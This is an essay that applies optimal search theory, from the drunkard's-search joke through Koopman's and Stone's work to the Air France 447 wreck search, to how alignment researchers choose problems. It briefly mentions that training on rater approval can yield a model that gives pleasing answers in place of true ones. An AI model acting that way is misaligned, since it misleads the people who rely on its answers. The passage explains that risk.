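# When it is rational to search where the light is: optimal search theory and the choice of alignment research problems

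## The drunkard's search and the question it raises

Optimal search theory is the branch of applied mathematics that studies how a searcher should divide a limited amount of effort, in hours, aircraft or money, among the places where the target (the thing searched for) might be. Mathematicians took up the problem in the 1940s for naval search, and the same mathematics applies to looking for a wreck on the sea floor, a set of keys or, more loosely, an idea that a research field needs.

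Places differ in how likely they are to hold the target and in how easily a searcher would see it there. Often the most likely place is also the one where the target would be easiest to see, and there is little to decide, but a well-known joke is about a case where these are different places.

A policeman finds a drunk man searching under a streetlight and asks what he has lost. The man says he has lost his keys, and they look together for a few minutes. The policeman then asks if he is sure he lost them there. The man says he lost them in the park, but he is looking under the streetlight because that is where the light is.

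The streetlight effect, or the drunkard's search, is the habit of searching where looking is easy rather than where the target is likely to be. People mostly use the joke to criticize researchers, who always have some reason to prefer a question they can answer to one they can't. Critics have also applied it to people who work on AI alignment. But searching under the lamp is sometimes the right choice, so it helps to do the arithmetic before accepting the criticism.

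### Where the joke comes from

Many versions of the story have no drunk, and several are about Nasreddin, a comic sage of Islamic folklore. In Microfables' *The Lost Key of Nasruddin* (2020), a retelling that follows the writer Idries Shah, Nasreddin's wife helps him search the yard for some time before she asks where he dropped the key. He dropped it in the basement but is searching the yard because the basement is dark. *Joke* (O'Toole, 2013), a series of postings to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, quotes a variant in which Nasreddin loses a ring, searches the dark room for a while without success, and only then moves out to the courtyard. Tradition places Nasreddin in the 13th century, but that is little evidence of the story's age, since the ring variant comes from a 1989 collection.

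An Indian version has a firmer date. In *Happiness Within*, a lecture in San Francisco, the Hindu teacher Rama Tirtha (1902) told of a woman who lost a needle in her house. She was too poor to afford a light, so she looked for it in the street, where there was a lantern. She explained that she could not search in the house and had to do something. Rama Tirtha compared her to people who look for happiness in outward things when its source is within them.

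The American joke appeared in print a little later. The earliest printing that O'Toole knew of in May 2013 was a Boston Herald column of 24 May 1924, in which a policeman finds a man on his hands and knees in Copley Square around midnight, looking for a two-dollar bill that he lost on Atlantic Avenue. The column, as quoted, doesn't say that the man is drunk, and the version that the scouting magazine *Boys' Life* printed in 1932 has no drunk either. The same thread, *Joke*, includes both the 1932 version and one from a 1945 joke dictionary, in which a drunk crawls in the gutter under a lamppost looking for a lost quarter.

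The American philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the story into the methodology of science with *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), a book about research in the behavioural sciences. His first complaint was against logicians. He distinguished the reasoning scientists actually use, which he called logic-in-use, from reconstructed logic, the tidied version that philosophers write down afterwards. Kaplan had trained among philosophers who could argue with great precision about what justifies the sentence "all crows are black", but he came to think that this precision had little to do with how anyone conducts an inquiry. He wrote that "the principle of the drunkard's search" spoiled much of the logic of behavioural science, and much of behavioural science as well.

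Kaplan offered this as an opinion, and it is plausible. But it depends on the drunkard in his story knowing that he dropped his key some distance from the lamp.

### What the searcher knows

Nearly everyone else in these tellings also knows where the lost item is. Nasreddin knows that the key is in the basement, and the man in Copley Square can name the street where he lost his money. The stories are funny because the searchers ignore the one piece of information that matters.

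Worley's AI alignment essay *Look Under the Light Post* tells the story differently. A man gets home from a bar without his keys. He had them when he left, so they are somewhere along the way, but there is no moon and the route has only one lamp. He searches under the lamp. When a policeman asks whether he dropped the keys there, he says he doesn't know. One reader objected that in the usual version the man knows where the keys are, and that the lesson is to look where you expect the answer to be. The reader is right about the joke, but Worley's man is in a common predicament, probably more common than Nasreddin's, and it is much less clear that he is doing anything wrong.

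The two stories are easy to confuse. The University of Cambridge's *The drunk and the lamppost* offers the joke as advice on choosing a research area, but its drunk is only "pretty sure" that his keys are somewhere else, which is far from knowing. Whether being pretty sure is enough to make his search irrational depends on quantities that the joke leaves out.

### Four quantities and a worked example

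Suppose the keys are either under the lamp or in the dark park next to it. The man thinks back over his evening and puts the chance that they are under the lamp at 20%, which leaves 80% for the park. These are his *prior probabilities*, the chances he assigns before he starts looking.

The next factor is *detectability*, the chance that a given amount of searching in a place will find the keys if they are there. Suppose ten minutes of searching under the lamp would find them nine times in ten, while ten minutes of feeling about in the grass would find them one time in ten. He will find the keys in a place only if they are there and he notices them, so he multiplies the probability that they are there by the detectability.

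- Ten minutes under the lamp: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
- Ten minutes in the park: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

The keys are four times as likely to be in the park, but he is more than twice as likely to find them in the next ten minutes if he looks under the lamp.

With the same detectabilities, the lamp is the better place to start as long as the chance that the keys are there is above 10%. A man who is "pretty sure" that he lost his keys in the park, say 85%, should therefore still begin under the lamp. Nasreddin should not, because his prior probability for the yard is zero, and better light cannot raise his chance of finding the keys there.

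Worley's man has an even easier case. His walk home is perhaps eight blocks long, or sixteen half-blocks, one of them lit. If he has no idea where the keys fell, each half-block has a one in sixteen chance of containing them. The lit half-block is then as likely as any dark one to have the keys, and it is far easier to search. There is a fifteen in sixteen chance that the keys are somewhere in the dark, but he can search only part of it in ten minutes.

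The time each search takes also matters. If a pass through the park took twenty minutes for the same one-in-ten chance, the park would offer 0.004 per minute against 0.018 under the lamp, which would strengthen the case for searching in the light. A torch that made the park easier to search would weaken it.

Then there is the *time available*. With ten minutes before the last bus, the man should spend them under the lamp. With the whole night ahead of him it would be absurd to spend all of it there, and the reason is that an unsuccessful search is itself evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, shows how much. Write $p$ for the prior probability that the keys are under the lamp and $d$ for the chance that one ten-minute search there finds them if they are. He searches for ten minutes and finds nothing. That could have happened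 in two ways: the keys were there and he missed them, with probability $p(1-d)$, or they were in the park all along, with probability $1-p$. The new probability for the lamp is the share that belongs to the first of these:

$$P(\text{lamp} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8} \approx 0.024$$

This is the *posterior probability*. The chance that the keys are under the lamp has dropped from 20% to about 2.4%, and the chance that they are in the park has risen to 97.6%. Another ten minutes under the lamp would succeed about 2% of the time, and ten minutes in the park nearly 10%. The man was right to start under the lamp, but he should now search the park, even though it is dark. Dividing a longer night between the two places takes a general rule, but the example already shows that the best place to search can change as the search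 goes on.

The same formula applies to some of the other characters. In one telling, an economist who has lost his keys somewhere in a dark parking lot has already checked under the streetlights twice and is checking there again. Unlike Nasreddin, he doesn't know where the keys are. But with the numbers above, after two failed searches the probability that they are in the lit area is about one in four hundred (assuming the second search was as careful as the first), so a third is close to pointless. Starting under the lamp may be sensible for the Cambridge drunk, but he also says that he doesn't want to search anywhere else, which commits him to the economist's mistake. The Nasreddin who looks for his ring in the room, fails and goes outside isn't responding to evidence, though he seems to be. He knows the ring fell in the room, so the probability that it is outside starts at zero, and Bayes'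 rule cannot raise it.

In Rama Tirtha's version of the story, the woman knows that her needle is in the house, but without a lamp she has no real chance of seeing it there. The probability that the needle is in a given place, multiplied by the chance of finding it there if it is, is effectively zero for both the house and the street. Searching either place is useless, so her best course is to borrow a light or wait for morning. The linguist Noam Chomsky used the joke to describe science, which he said "has no other choice" than to look where the light is. This defends science only if the key might be in the light, or if work done in the light makes the dark easier to search.

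### Alignment research as a search

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend, including when the systems become more capable than the people checking on them. Developers make a modern AI model by running an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers inside it until its outputs score well, rather than by writing out its behaviour line by line. This makes alignment difficult because a model can score well for reasons nobody intended. For example, if human raters reward the answers they like, training may produce a model that gives pleasing answers instead of true ones. Alignment researchers take quite different approaches to the problem. Some study what happens inside trained models, which is called interpretability. Others test models for dangerous behaviour, or look for ways in which people could check work that is too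 hard for them to do themselves. A few study the mathematics of idealised agents rather than existing systems.

If we treat alignment research as a search, these research areas are the places to look, effort is measured in researcher-years, and the target is a result that would make advanced AI safer. The prior probability of an area is the chance that it contains such a result. Detectability is the chance that a given number of researcher-years would find the result if it is there. An area is well lit when an experiment takes a day, the outcome is a number, and a newcomer can learn the tools in a month or two, and it is dark when people aren't yet sure what would count as an experiment. Cost includes salaries, computing, and the attention of the few people able to supervise the work. The time available runs out when somebody builds the systems the field needed the result for.

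The light also depends on who is looking. Worley's main point was that people bring their own lamps, made of what they know and are good at, and that a field can cover more ground if each person searches under their own lamp and calls out on finding something. Worley still advised picking problems that one believes to be relevant, especially those that others neglect. *Look Under the Light Post* warns that applying Bible scholarship to research on world hunger would very likely waste everyone's time. In the terms of the example, a Bible scholar has excellent light there, but the prior probability that the solution is there is close to zero.

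The drunkard's search differs from research in several ways. The keys exist, and there is one set of them, so the probabilities for the lamp and the park must add up to one. A research problem may have no solution, as Worley conceded. Some probability must therefore go to there being no solution, and each failed search raises it a little. There may also be several results worth finding, in which case the first find doesn't end the search. Worley guessed that alignment will take many people solving many subproblems, which would be like the man needing his keys, his wallet and his coat before he can go home.

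The prior probabilities are also much less well grounded for research areas. The man with the eight-block walk can estimate his by counting blocks, but researchers have only judgment to rely on. The people best placed to judge an area have often spent years working in it, which gives them knowledge and also a reason to think well of it.

The most serious difficulty may be recognizing a solution. A man who sees his keys knows they are his, and he can try them in the door if he has any doubt. A method for aligning AI systems, however, might pass every test that researchers can devise on present models and then fail on a more capable one. A field can therefore stop searching because it has accepted a false solution, an error that the standard search model leaves out. It can also overlook a real solution. Worley allowed that people may already know the solution but not have put it together, in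 which case part of it lies somewhere researchers have already searched and ruled out.

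## How to divide effort between a lit place and a dark one

The man in the example should move to the park after ten fruitless minutes under the lamp. But he may have the whole night to search, and he can't tell from the arithmetic so far how long to stay there or whether to ever return to the lamp. The US Navy had the same problem in the Second World War when it used planes and ships to search for enemy submarines.

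### From submarines to a general theory

The physicist Philip Morse headed the Navy's Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group, which issued its first report on the submarine search problem in May 1942. In *Search Theory* (1974), Morse recalled that the wartime theory was rudimentary but helped the Navy draw up better search plans than its earlier, more intuitive ones. Bernard Koopman, a mathematician in the group, wrote up the results in a confidential 1946 report, *Search and Screening*.

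In *The Optimum Distribution of Effort*, Koopman (1953) asked how to divide a limited amount of effort between two related tasks, a problem that has little to do with the sea. Three papers on the theory of search followed in 1956 and 1957. The last, Koopman (1957), deals with where to search and covers much of the same material as a chapter of the confidential report, but by a different method.

Lawrence Stone, who had helped search for a lost American submarine in 1968, gave the theory its standard form in his 1975 book *Theory of Optimal Search*. According to *Search Theory* (2017), a profile of Stone by the operations research society INFORMS, the book won the Lanchester Prize, but Koopman thought it had too much abstract mathematics and too little physics, and Stone came to agree.

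Some evidence suggests that the theory works in practice. For a time around 1980, the Navy planned submarine searches in the Pacific both by hand and with a program built by Stone's company. Stone's team compared the two methods and found that the program roughly doubled the chance of detection. Finding these moving submarines was a harder problem than Koopman's original one, where the target stays still.

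### How the chance of success grows with effort

The *detection function* gives the detectability of a place for each amount of effort spent there. Koopman used an exponential one:

$$b(y) = 1 - e^{-wy}$$

Here $y$ is the effort in hours, and $w$ is the *detection rate*, which is high in a well-lit place and low in a dark one.

The formula comes from how people search by eye. Morse explained that the eye rests on one spot for a quarter to half a second, sees fine detail only within a few degrees of it, and then jumps somewhere else. Suppose the glances fall at random and each has a small chance $g$ of catching the target. The chance of missing it $n$ times in a row is $(1-g)^n$, which is very close to $e^{-ng}$. Glances come at a steady rate, so $ng$ is proportional to the time spent, and writing it as $wy$ gives Koopman's formula.

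The returns diminish because a growing share of the glances fall on ground the searcher has already seen. If the target is there, a searcher with a detection rate of 1 per hour has a 63% chance of finding it within one hour, 86% within two and 95% within three. Morse reported that the formula fits fairly well with how long people take to find a particular book on unsorted shelves. They scan 100 to 200 books a minute. At 150 a minute, someone searching 600 books has a detection rate of a quarter per minute, and so a 63% chance of finding the book within four minutes.

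A methodical searcher who covered the ground in strips, with no gaps or overlaps, would be certain of success by the time the random searcher had a 63% chance. *An Introduction to Search Theory* (Braga, 1974), a text for naval staff officers, treats these two cases as limits, with most real searches somewhere between them. Navigators make errors, so their strips overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. For the same reason, *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) calls the random model conservative but realistic.

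The exponential formula isn't realistic for every search. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1961), written at the oil company Esso, de Guenin accepted it for many military searches but saw definite drawbacks in other uses, and worked out a rule that doesn't require it. Engler's examples of those other uses are prospecting and oil exploration. The argument that follows mostly needs diminishing returns, and the exponential function keeps the formulas short.

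### The rule

Number the places $1, 2, \dots, n$. Place $i$ has prior probability $p_i$ and detection rate $w_i$, and the searcher spends $y_i$ hours there. He has $E$ hours in total and wants the best chance of finding the target:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\left(1 - e^{-w_i y_i}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i = E, \quad y_i \ge 0$$

A little more time in place $i$ raises this chance at the rate

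$$p_i w_i e^{-w_i y_i}$$

This is the *search index* of the place. The factor $p_i e^{-w_i y_i}$ is the probability that the target is there and the searcher has missed it so far, and $w_i$ is how fast he would find it if it is there. The index falls as he searches there.

Suppose he has divided his time so that two places he searches have different indexes. He could take a minute from the place with the lower index, give it to the other, and improve his chances. So in the best division every place that gets any time must end with the same index. Call this common level $\lambda$. A place whose index is below $\lambda$ before he has spent any time there gets nothing, because a first minute in it would be worth less than a last minute anywhere else. Setting $p_i w_i e^{-w_i y_i} = \lambda$ and solving for the time gives

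$$y_i = \frac{1}{w_i}\ln\frac{p_i w_i}{\lambda} \quad \text{if } p_i w_i > \lambda, \qquad y_i = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The searcher picks the $\lambda$ at which these times add up to $E$. With more hours available, $\lambda$ is lower and more places get a share.

This shows what the best division must look like. Richardson (1986), in *Search Theory*, gives a short proof that nothing else does better. Imagine that the searcher pays a charge of $\lambda$ for every hour. In each place separately, the time $y_i$ above maximises the chance of success there minus the charge. Write $P$ for the total chance of success and $C$ for the total hours of a plan. Then for the plan $y^*$ above and any rival plan $y$,

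$$P(y^*) - \lambda C(y^*) \;\ge\; P(y) - \lambda C(y)$$

and so

$$P(y^*) - P(y) \;\ge\; \lambda\,\bigl(C(y^*) - C(y)\bigr)$$

If the rival uses no more hours than $y^*$, the right-hand side is zero or more, so the rival's chance of success can't be higher.

When there are many places, the searcher still has to find $\lambda$, and Charnes and Cooper (1958), in *The Theory of Search*, recast the problem so that standard linear programming methods could solve it. The optimal allocation can give the less promising regions no effort at all, which Morse remarked goes against intuition. Most people would probably want to give every place at least a quick look.

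### The lamp and the park

In the earlier example, ten minutes under the lamp would find the keys nine times in ten if they were there. Now suppose the lamp lights a wide stretch of long grass, where the search is slower. The detection rate is 1 per hour under the lamp and 0.1 per hour in the park. The prior probabilities are still 0.2 for the lamp and 0.8 for the park.

At the start the index is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 under the lamp and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 in the park, so the man begins under the lamp. He stays there until the lamp's index has dropped to the park's:

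$$0.2\,e^{-y} = 0.08, \qquad y = \ln 2.5 \approx 0.92 \text{ hours}$$

That is 55 minutes. From then on he has to keep the two indexes equal as they fall. The park's detection rate is a tenth of the lamp's, so he needs ten minutes in the park to lower its index by the same proportion as one minute under the lamp. He therefore gives 1/11 of any further time to the lamp and 10/11 to the park. (These are also the posterior probabilities at that point. After 55 minutes the chance that the keys are under the lamp has fallen from 20% to 1/11, and as long as he divides his time this way it stays there.)

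If he has ten hours, he spends about 1.75 hours under the lamp and 8.25 hours in the park, which gives him a 61% chance of finding the keys. The table compares this with staying in one place all night.

| Time available | Best plan | Lamp only | Park only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| 2 hours | 20% | 17% | 15% |
| 10 hours | 61% | 20% | 51% |
| 24 hours | 89% | 20% | 73% |

For a little over two and a half hours, the drunkard who searches only under the lamp has a better chance of success than a man who searches only in the park. After that the drunkard falls behind, and his chance of success never exceeds 20%.

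Braga made a similar comparison for four equal squares of sea with the same detection rate, probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and two hours of flying time in total. Spending all the time on the likeliest square succeeded 34.6% of the time, an even split 39.4%, and a split in proportion to probability 44.0%. Braga's best guess was to split the time proportionally among the first three squares and skip the last, which succeeded 45.0% of the time. The optimal split also skipped the last square and succeeded about 45.5% of the time.

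So a searcher can miss the exact optimum and lose very little. If the man with ten hours spent two under the lamp and eight in the park, his chance of success would fall by only a fraction of a percentage point. The larger mistakes are staying in one place too long and following a rule of thumb that sounds a lot like the correct one.

### The order of search and the total effort

The man should choose where to search first by multiplying probability by detectability, starting where the product is highest and moving on when it falls to the level of another place. The total effort he spends in each place should not track that product.

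Suppose the man takes the slogan literally and divides his ten hours in the ratio of the two products, 0.2 to 0.08. He spends a little over seven hours under the lamp and less than three in the park. He finds the keys 40% of the time, which is less often than if he had spent all ten hours in the park.

But good light also lets him finish sooner. If the keys are under the lamp, he has a 95% chance of finding them within three hours, and four more hours add almost nothing. We can see the effect by changing only the detection rate under the lamp and keeping the park and the ten hours the same.

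| Detection rate under the lamp, per hour | Time there in the best ten-hour plan |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | none |
| 0.2 | 1 hour |
| 0.5 | 2 hours |
| 1 | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 10 | 25 minutes |

When the ground under the lamp is no brighter than the park, the man should search only the park, because the keys are probably there. As the lamp gets brighter, he should start spending some of his time under it, but as it gets brighter still, he needs less and less time to search there.

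The formula $y = \frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{pw}{\lambda}$ has both effects in it. The logarithm grows with $w$ and the factor $1/w$ shrinks. Holding $\lambda$ fixed, which is nearly right for one place among many, the slope is

$$\frac{dy}{dw} = \frac{1 - \ln(pw/\lambda)}{w^2}$$

The time is zero until $w$ reaches $\lambda/p$, rises until $w = e\lambda/p$, and then falls as the place gets brighter. At the peak, $wy = 1$, so the searcher has a 63% chance of finding the target if it is there.

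*The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) gives an example with two equally likely places and detection rates of 1 and 2. The searcher starts in the easier place, but once he has begun on both, he puts only a third of any further effort into the easier one. After about 1.4 units of total effort, he has put the same amount into each place, and beyond that the harder place has received more.

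If the search lasts long enough, the prior probabilities have little effect on how the man divides his time. They determine where he starts and how long he searches there before trying the other place, but after that the shares of further time depend only on the detection rates. If he had given the lamp a 50% chance instead of 20%, he would have stayed there longer at first and then given it the same 1/11 of his further time. Researchers could likewise be right to begin in the best-lit area of their field and still spend most of their years elsewhere.

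### Deadlines

If the park is darker, with a detection rate of 0.01 per hour, its index starts at 0.008, and the lamp's index takes $\ln 25 \approx 3.2$ hours to fall that far. A man with only three hours to search should spend all of them under the lamp, even though he thinks there is an 80% chance that the keys are in the park. Even with ten hours, the best plan finds the keys only 24% of the time, compared with 20% for staying under the lamp.

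A short deadline generally favours the lit place. When there is little time, $\lambda$ is high, and only the places with the highest products of probability and detection rate get any search time. Morse gives a naval example in which the sensors are equally good everywhere. The target has a 40% chance of being in a small area, a fifth of the whole, and a 60% chance of being in the rest. The small area is in effect the lit one, because a plane can cover it faster. If the planes can sweep only about a quarter of the total area, all the effort should go to the small area, although the target is one and a half times as likely to be in the rest. If they can sweep half, a little under half of the effort should go to the small area.

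But this assumes the deadline is the same everywhere. Stone's example is a search for a survivor who may be on a raft or in the water. The raft is easier to see, so looking for it first would probably give the best chance of finding the survivor. A person in the water won't live as long, though, so looking there first gives a better chance of saving a life.

A deadline that applies only to the dark place is a reason to search there first, and an example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the survivor is equally likely to be in a raft or swimming, and the detection rate is 1 per hour for a raft and 0.5 for a swimmer. The rescuers have three hours, but a swimmer survives for only one. If they follow the ordinary index for the first hour and then look only for the raft, they save the survivor 52% of the time. If they spend the whole first hour looking for a swimmer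 and then look for the raft, they save the survivor 63% of the time. Nakai (1982), in *Optimal Search for an Object with a Random Lifetime*, studied the general problem, in which the target's lifetime is uncertain and depends on where it is.

The searcher may also be able to light the dark place. *Search with Improvements of Detection Rates* (1987) considers a searcher who can spend effort on raising the detection rates as well as on searching, as people do when they look for a lost ball in a field. Suppose that, in the darkest version of the park, a torch would raise the detection rate from 0.01 to 0.1. A man with ten hours could spend seven of them fetching it and still have a better chance of success than if he searched without it.

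None of this gives Nasreddin a reason to search the yard, because his index there stays at zero however much time he has. A tiny probability has almost the same effect. If the chance that the keys are under the lamp were one in a thousand, with the original detection rates, the man should search the park for 46 hours before he starts searching under the lamp.

### Searching in separate looks

So far the man has been able to cut his time as finely as he likes. Often a search comes in separate looks, each of which takes a fixed time and either finds the target or doesn't: a dive, a drilled well, an experiment. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, sets out the classic solution. The target is in one of several boxes. Looking in a box takes time $t$ and finds the target with probability $q$ if it is there, independently of earlier looks. The $m$th look in a box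 then succeeds with probability $p\,q(1-q)^{m-1}$, since the target has to be there and all the earlier looks have to have missed it. The index is this probability per unit of time:

$$\frac{p\,q\,(1-q)^{m-1}}{t}$$

The searcher should always take the look with the highest index. The statistician David Blackwell found this rule first, and Black proved it independently in 1965.

In the first version of the lamp and the park, where each search takes ten minutes, the first look under the lamp is worth 0.18 and the second only 0.018. The first look in the park is worth 0.08, and each later one is worth a tenth less than the one before. By this rule, the man should look under the lamp once and then spend two and a half hours on fifteen looks in the park. After that, a second look under the lamp is worth more than another one in the park.

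Black's proof uses a graph with time on the horizontal axis and the probability that the searcher still hasn't found the target on the vertical axis. Each look is a rectangle, as wide as the time it takes and as tall as that probability just before it. The total area of the rectangles is the expected search time. Black then cuts a triangle off the top of each rectangle, with a base equal to the time the look takes and a height equal to the chance that the look succeeds. Any search that goes on until it finds the target must allow for every possible look in every box, so changing the order only rearranges the same triangles, and their total area stays the same.

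The remaining area lies under a falling line made up of the triangles' sloping sides. It is smallest when the steepest triangles come first, so that the line falls fastest at the start. A triangle's slope is its height divided by its base, which is the index. The searcher can follow this order because the index of a box falls with every look, so he never has to take the third look in a box before the second.

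If one look in a box always finds a target that is there, $q$ is 1 and the rule is to rank the boxes by $p/t$. Lidbetter points out that this is the same as a well-known rule for scheduling jobs.

Black's picture is about the average time to find the target, but a searcher with a fixed budget cares more about whether he finds it before the budget runs out. Kadane (1967), in *The Role of the Neyman-Pearson Lemma In the Theory of Discrete Search*, showed that the same order also maximises that chance, though it can fall short when the last look doesn't fit in the budget. Suppose a searcher has thirty minutes. One look takes twenty minutes and has a 30% chance of success, and two others, in different boxes, take fifteen minutes each and have a 20% chance each. The long look has the higher index, but it leaves only ten minutes, which is too short for another look. The two short ones fit exactly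 and give him a 40% chance. Kadane noted that the error should be very small when each look takes little time compared with the budget.

### Plans that survive a budget cut

The man with ten hours may have to stop early because it starts to rain or his friends are leaving. He would like a plan that, whenever he stops, has given him at least as high a chance of success as any other way of spending the same effort. Search theorists call such a plan *uniformly optimal*.

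The rule above produces a plan that is optimal whenever the search stops. As the total hours increase, $\lambda$ falls, and the formula never gives any place less time. The best five-hour plan is therefore the first five hours of the best ten-hour plan, so the man doesn't need to know in advance whether he has five hours or ten. Hong (2022), in *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans*, compares this to gradually lowering a bar. A place joins the search when the bar comes down to its attractiveness, and the searcher stops lowering the bar when his budget runs out.

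Order matters even when the total time in each place is the same. Suppose the man correctly works out that he should spend eight and a quarter of his ten hours in the park and the rest under the lamp, and he searches the park first. After ten hours, his chance of having found the keys is 61%, the same as with the uniformly optimal plan. But if he has to stop after five hours, his chance is 31%, compared with 39% under that plan.

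A uniformly optimal plan also gives the shortest expected search, as Richardson notes, because it keeps the chance of not yet having found the keys as low as possible at every moment. With such a plan, the man finds his keys in ten and a half hours on average, compared with more than sixteen if he splits his time evenly between the two places.

The same property also applies when the searcher gets more effort than he planned for. Engler describes Koopman's result that if a search fails and the searcher then gets more effort, the best way to allocate it brings every region to the total it would have had if he had known about the extra effort from the start. He learns from the failure, but it gives him no reason to regret his original plan, which already assumed he hadn't found the target yet. This depends on his knowing the detection rates. If he is unsure of them, he also learns something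 about them from a failed search.

It also depends on diminishing returns. Suppose the man can't search the park until he has spent five hours clearing brush, after which he would see the keys at once if they were there. If he has only one hour, he should spend it under the lamp. If he has exactly five, he should spend them all clearing brush, which gives him an 80% chance of finding the keys, because an hour under the lamp would leave him too little time to finish clearing. No single plan is best for both deadlines. A searcher who always follows the highest index would never start on the park, because the first hour of clearing has no chance of finding anything. Research areas that need years of groundwork before they can produce a result are probably more like this park than like the places in Koopman's model.

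Finally, a plan is optimal only by the searcher's own probabilities. Koopman disliked using subjective probabilities. Stone answered that search theory is very hard to apply without them, which seems right, since nobody has a long record of where this man drops his keys. But the man's actual chances depend on where the keys are. If they are in the park, the best ten-hour plan has a 56% chance of finding them, while spending all ten hours there would have given him a 63% chance. If they are under the lamp, the plan has an 82% chance, and staying there would have made finding them almost certain. In the 2026 paper, Hong argues that no search plan can be guaranteed to maximise the true chance of success at every moment, since the searcher would already have to know where the target is.

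Hong also proves that if the search goes on long enough, the true chance of success under the optimal plan approaches 100%, even when the prior probabilities were poor. The exception is a place the searcher has wrongly given a probability of zero, because he will never look there.

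## What an unsuccessful search shows

Every plan so far assumes that the searcher knows how well he can see in each place. He needs this knowledge to decide where to look and, if he finds nothing, what to conclude. If he overestimates how well he can see under the lamp, he will rule out that spot too early and may spend the rest of the night searching a park where he didn't drop his keys.

In the first version of the example, ten fruitless minutes under the lamp cut the chance that the keys were there from 20% to 2.4%. The drop was that large because a search there would have found them nine times in ten. The relationship is simplest in odds. (A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4.) If a search finds a target that is there with probability $d$, then finding nothing multiplies the odds that it is there by $1-d$:

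$$\text{odds after failure} = \text{odds before} \times (1-d)$$

The table applies this to a place that starts with a 50% chance of holding the target.

| Chance that the search would have found it | Probability after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 77% | 19% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

The difference between a 90% and a 99% chance of seeing the target may seem small to a searcher, but if he assumes 99%, the odds he gives a place after a failed search are only a tenth of what they would be if he assumed 90%. The man in the joke is drunk, so even 90% may be too high for him. If his real chance of seeing the keys under the lamp was 50%, he should still give them an 11% chance of being there after he fails to find them, more than four times the figure he would get by assuming 90%.

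When a search under the lamp fails, the probability of that spot falls and the probabilities of all the other places rise by the same factor. If the man thought the park twice as likely as the bar before the search, he should still think so.

### The search for Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France airliner flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris disappeared in stormy weather over the Atlantic with 228 people on board. The BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, worked out from the time the plane's messages stopped that it must have come down within 40 nautical miles of its last reported position. That left a circle of about 5,000 square nautical miles to search, and the wreck lay about 14,000 feet down.

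By July 2010, four searches for the wreck of Air France Flight 447 had failed. The BEA then asked a team that included Lawrence Stone, whose book had given search theory its standard form, to work out where the wreck was likely to be. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe their method in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*.

They set the prior probabilities by combining three estimates of where the plane might be. A crash like this happens once, so they had no long record to count from and weighted the estimates by judgment. The first, weighted 35%, assumed the plane was equally likely to be anywhere in the circle. The second, also weighted 35%, was based on nine earlier accidents in which an airliner went out of control at cruising altitude. All nine had come down within 20 nautical miles of where the trouble began, so nearly all of this estimate's probability lay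 near the last known position. The third, weighted 30%, used winds and currents to trace the bodies recovered by ships back to where they had been at the time of the crash. It got the lowest weight because the currents were so uncertain that the result spread far beyond the circle.

The team drew 75,000 points from this mixture, each a possible location of the wreck. For each point, they estimated the probability that each failed search would have found the wreck if it had been there, and they reduced the point's weight accordingly.

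| Search | Dates | Assumed chance of success where it looked |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and ships looking for debris | 1–6 June 2009 | Varied by place, with a 70% chance that the whole effort was ineffective |
| Ships listening for the flight recorders' beacons | 10 June–10 July 2009 | 77% |
| Sonar south of the last known position | August 2009 | 90% |
| Sonar, mostly north and west of it | April–May 2010 | 90% |

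The team used the 70% in the top row because they didn't believe their own calculation. From Coast Guard tables for how easily an aircrew can spot a four-man raft, they had calculated that almost six days of searching would probably turn up some debris. Since it hadn't, they concluded that something unknown had probably gone wrong. With the 70%, the failed search could cut the weight of a point by 30% at most.

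The searchers had better evidence that the sonar was working, because its operators had picked out objects as small as oil drums on the sea floor. The 2010 search covered a rectangle that oceanographers had drawn from their drift calculations and described as a 95% confidence zone. Anyone who accepted that figure should still have given the rectangle a 66% chance of containing the wreck after the sonar found nothing, and searched it again.

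The 77% for the beacons is the team's estimate of the chance that the ships would hear at least one beacon within 1,730 metres of their track. Each of the plane's two flight recorders carried a beacon that should have sent out a sound signal for about 40 days after it touched water. The team calculated that the ships had at least a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within that range, but went no higher than 90% because, in their experience, makers and operators overrate their equipment. In earlier crashes about 80% of beacons had survived. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 92%. If they always survived or failed together, as they might if mounted close to each other, it was 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. The team gave the first figure a quarter of the weight and the second three quarters, which comes to 77%.

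Suppose the area where the ships listened had started with a 50% chance of holding the wreck. If the ships had a 77% chance of hearing a beacon from a wreck in that area, hearing nothing would cut the 50% to 19%. But if the crash had destroyed both beacons, the ships would have heard nothing wherever the wreck was, and the chance should have stayed at 50%.

The team had allowed for dead beacons in the 77% but still had doubts, so it drew a second map that assumed both beacons were dead and ignored the silence. This restored a high probability to the area near the last known position, which the ships had covered thoroughly. In 2011 the BEA used the team's work to plan a new search that began there, and it found the wreck on 3 April, after a week. The wreck lay in an area that the second map had given a high probability. The BEA later recovered a recorder with its beacon still attached, connected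 the beacon to a fully charged battery and got no signal.

Stone and colleagues believe that searchers could have found the wreck up to a year earlier if they had planned the 2010 search in the same way. They were judging their own work, and one success is limited evidence for a method, but they drew the dead-beacon map before anyone knew where the wreck was. The 77% estimate was also reasonable, given the survival record of the beacons. The team was right to plan for the other 23%, because outcomes with that probability happen quite often.

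In hindsight, they thought they should have used the drift calculation to adjust the other two accounts instead of treating it as an alternative to them, because the bodies had drifted from the wreck however the plane came down. They also thought they should have worked out the probabilities for the wreck's location and the failure of the beacons jointly.

### One fault behind several failures

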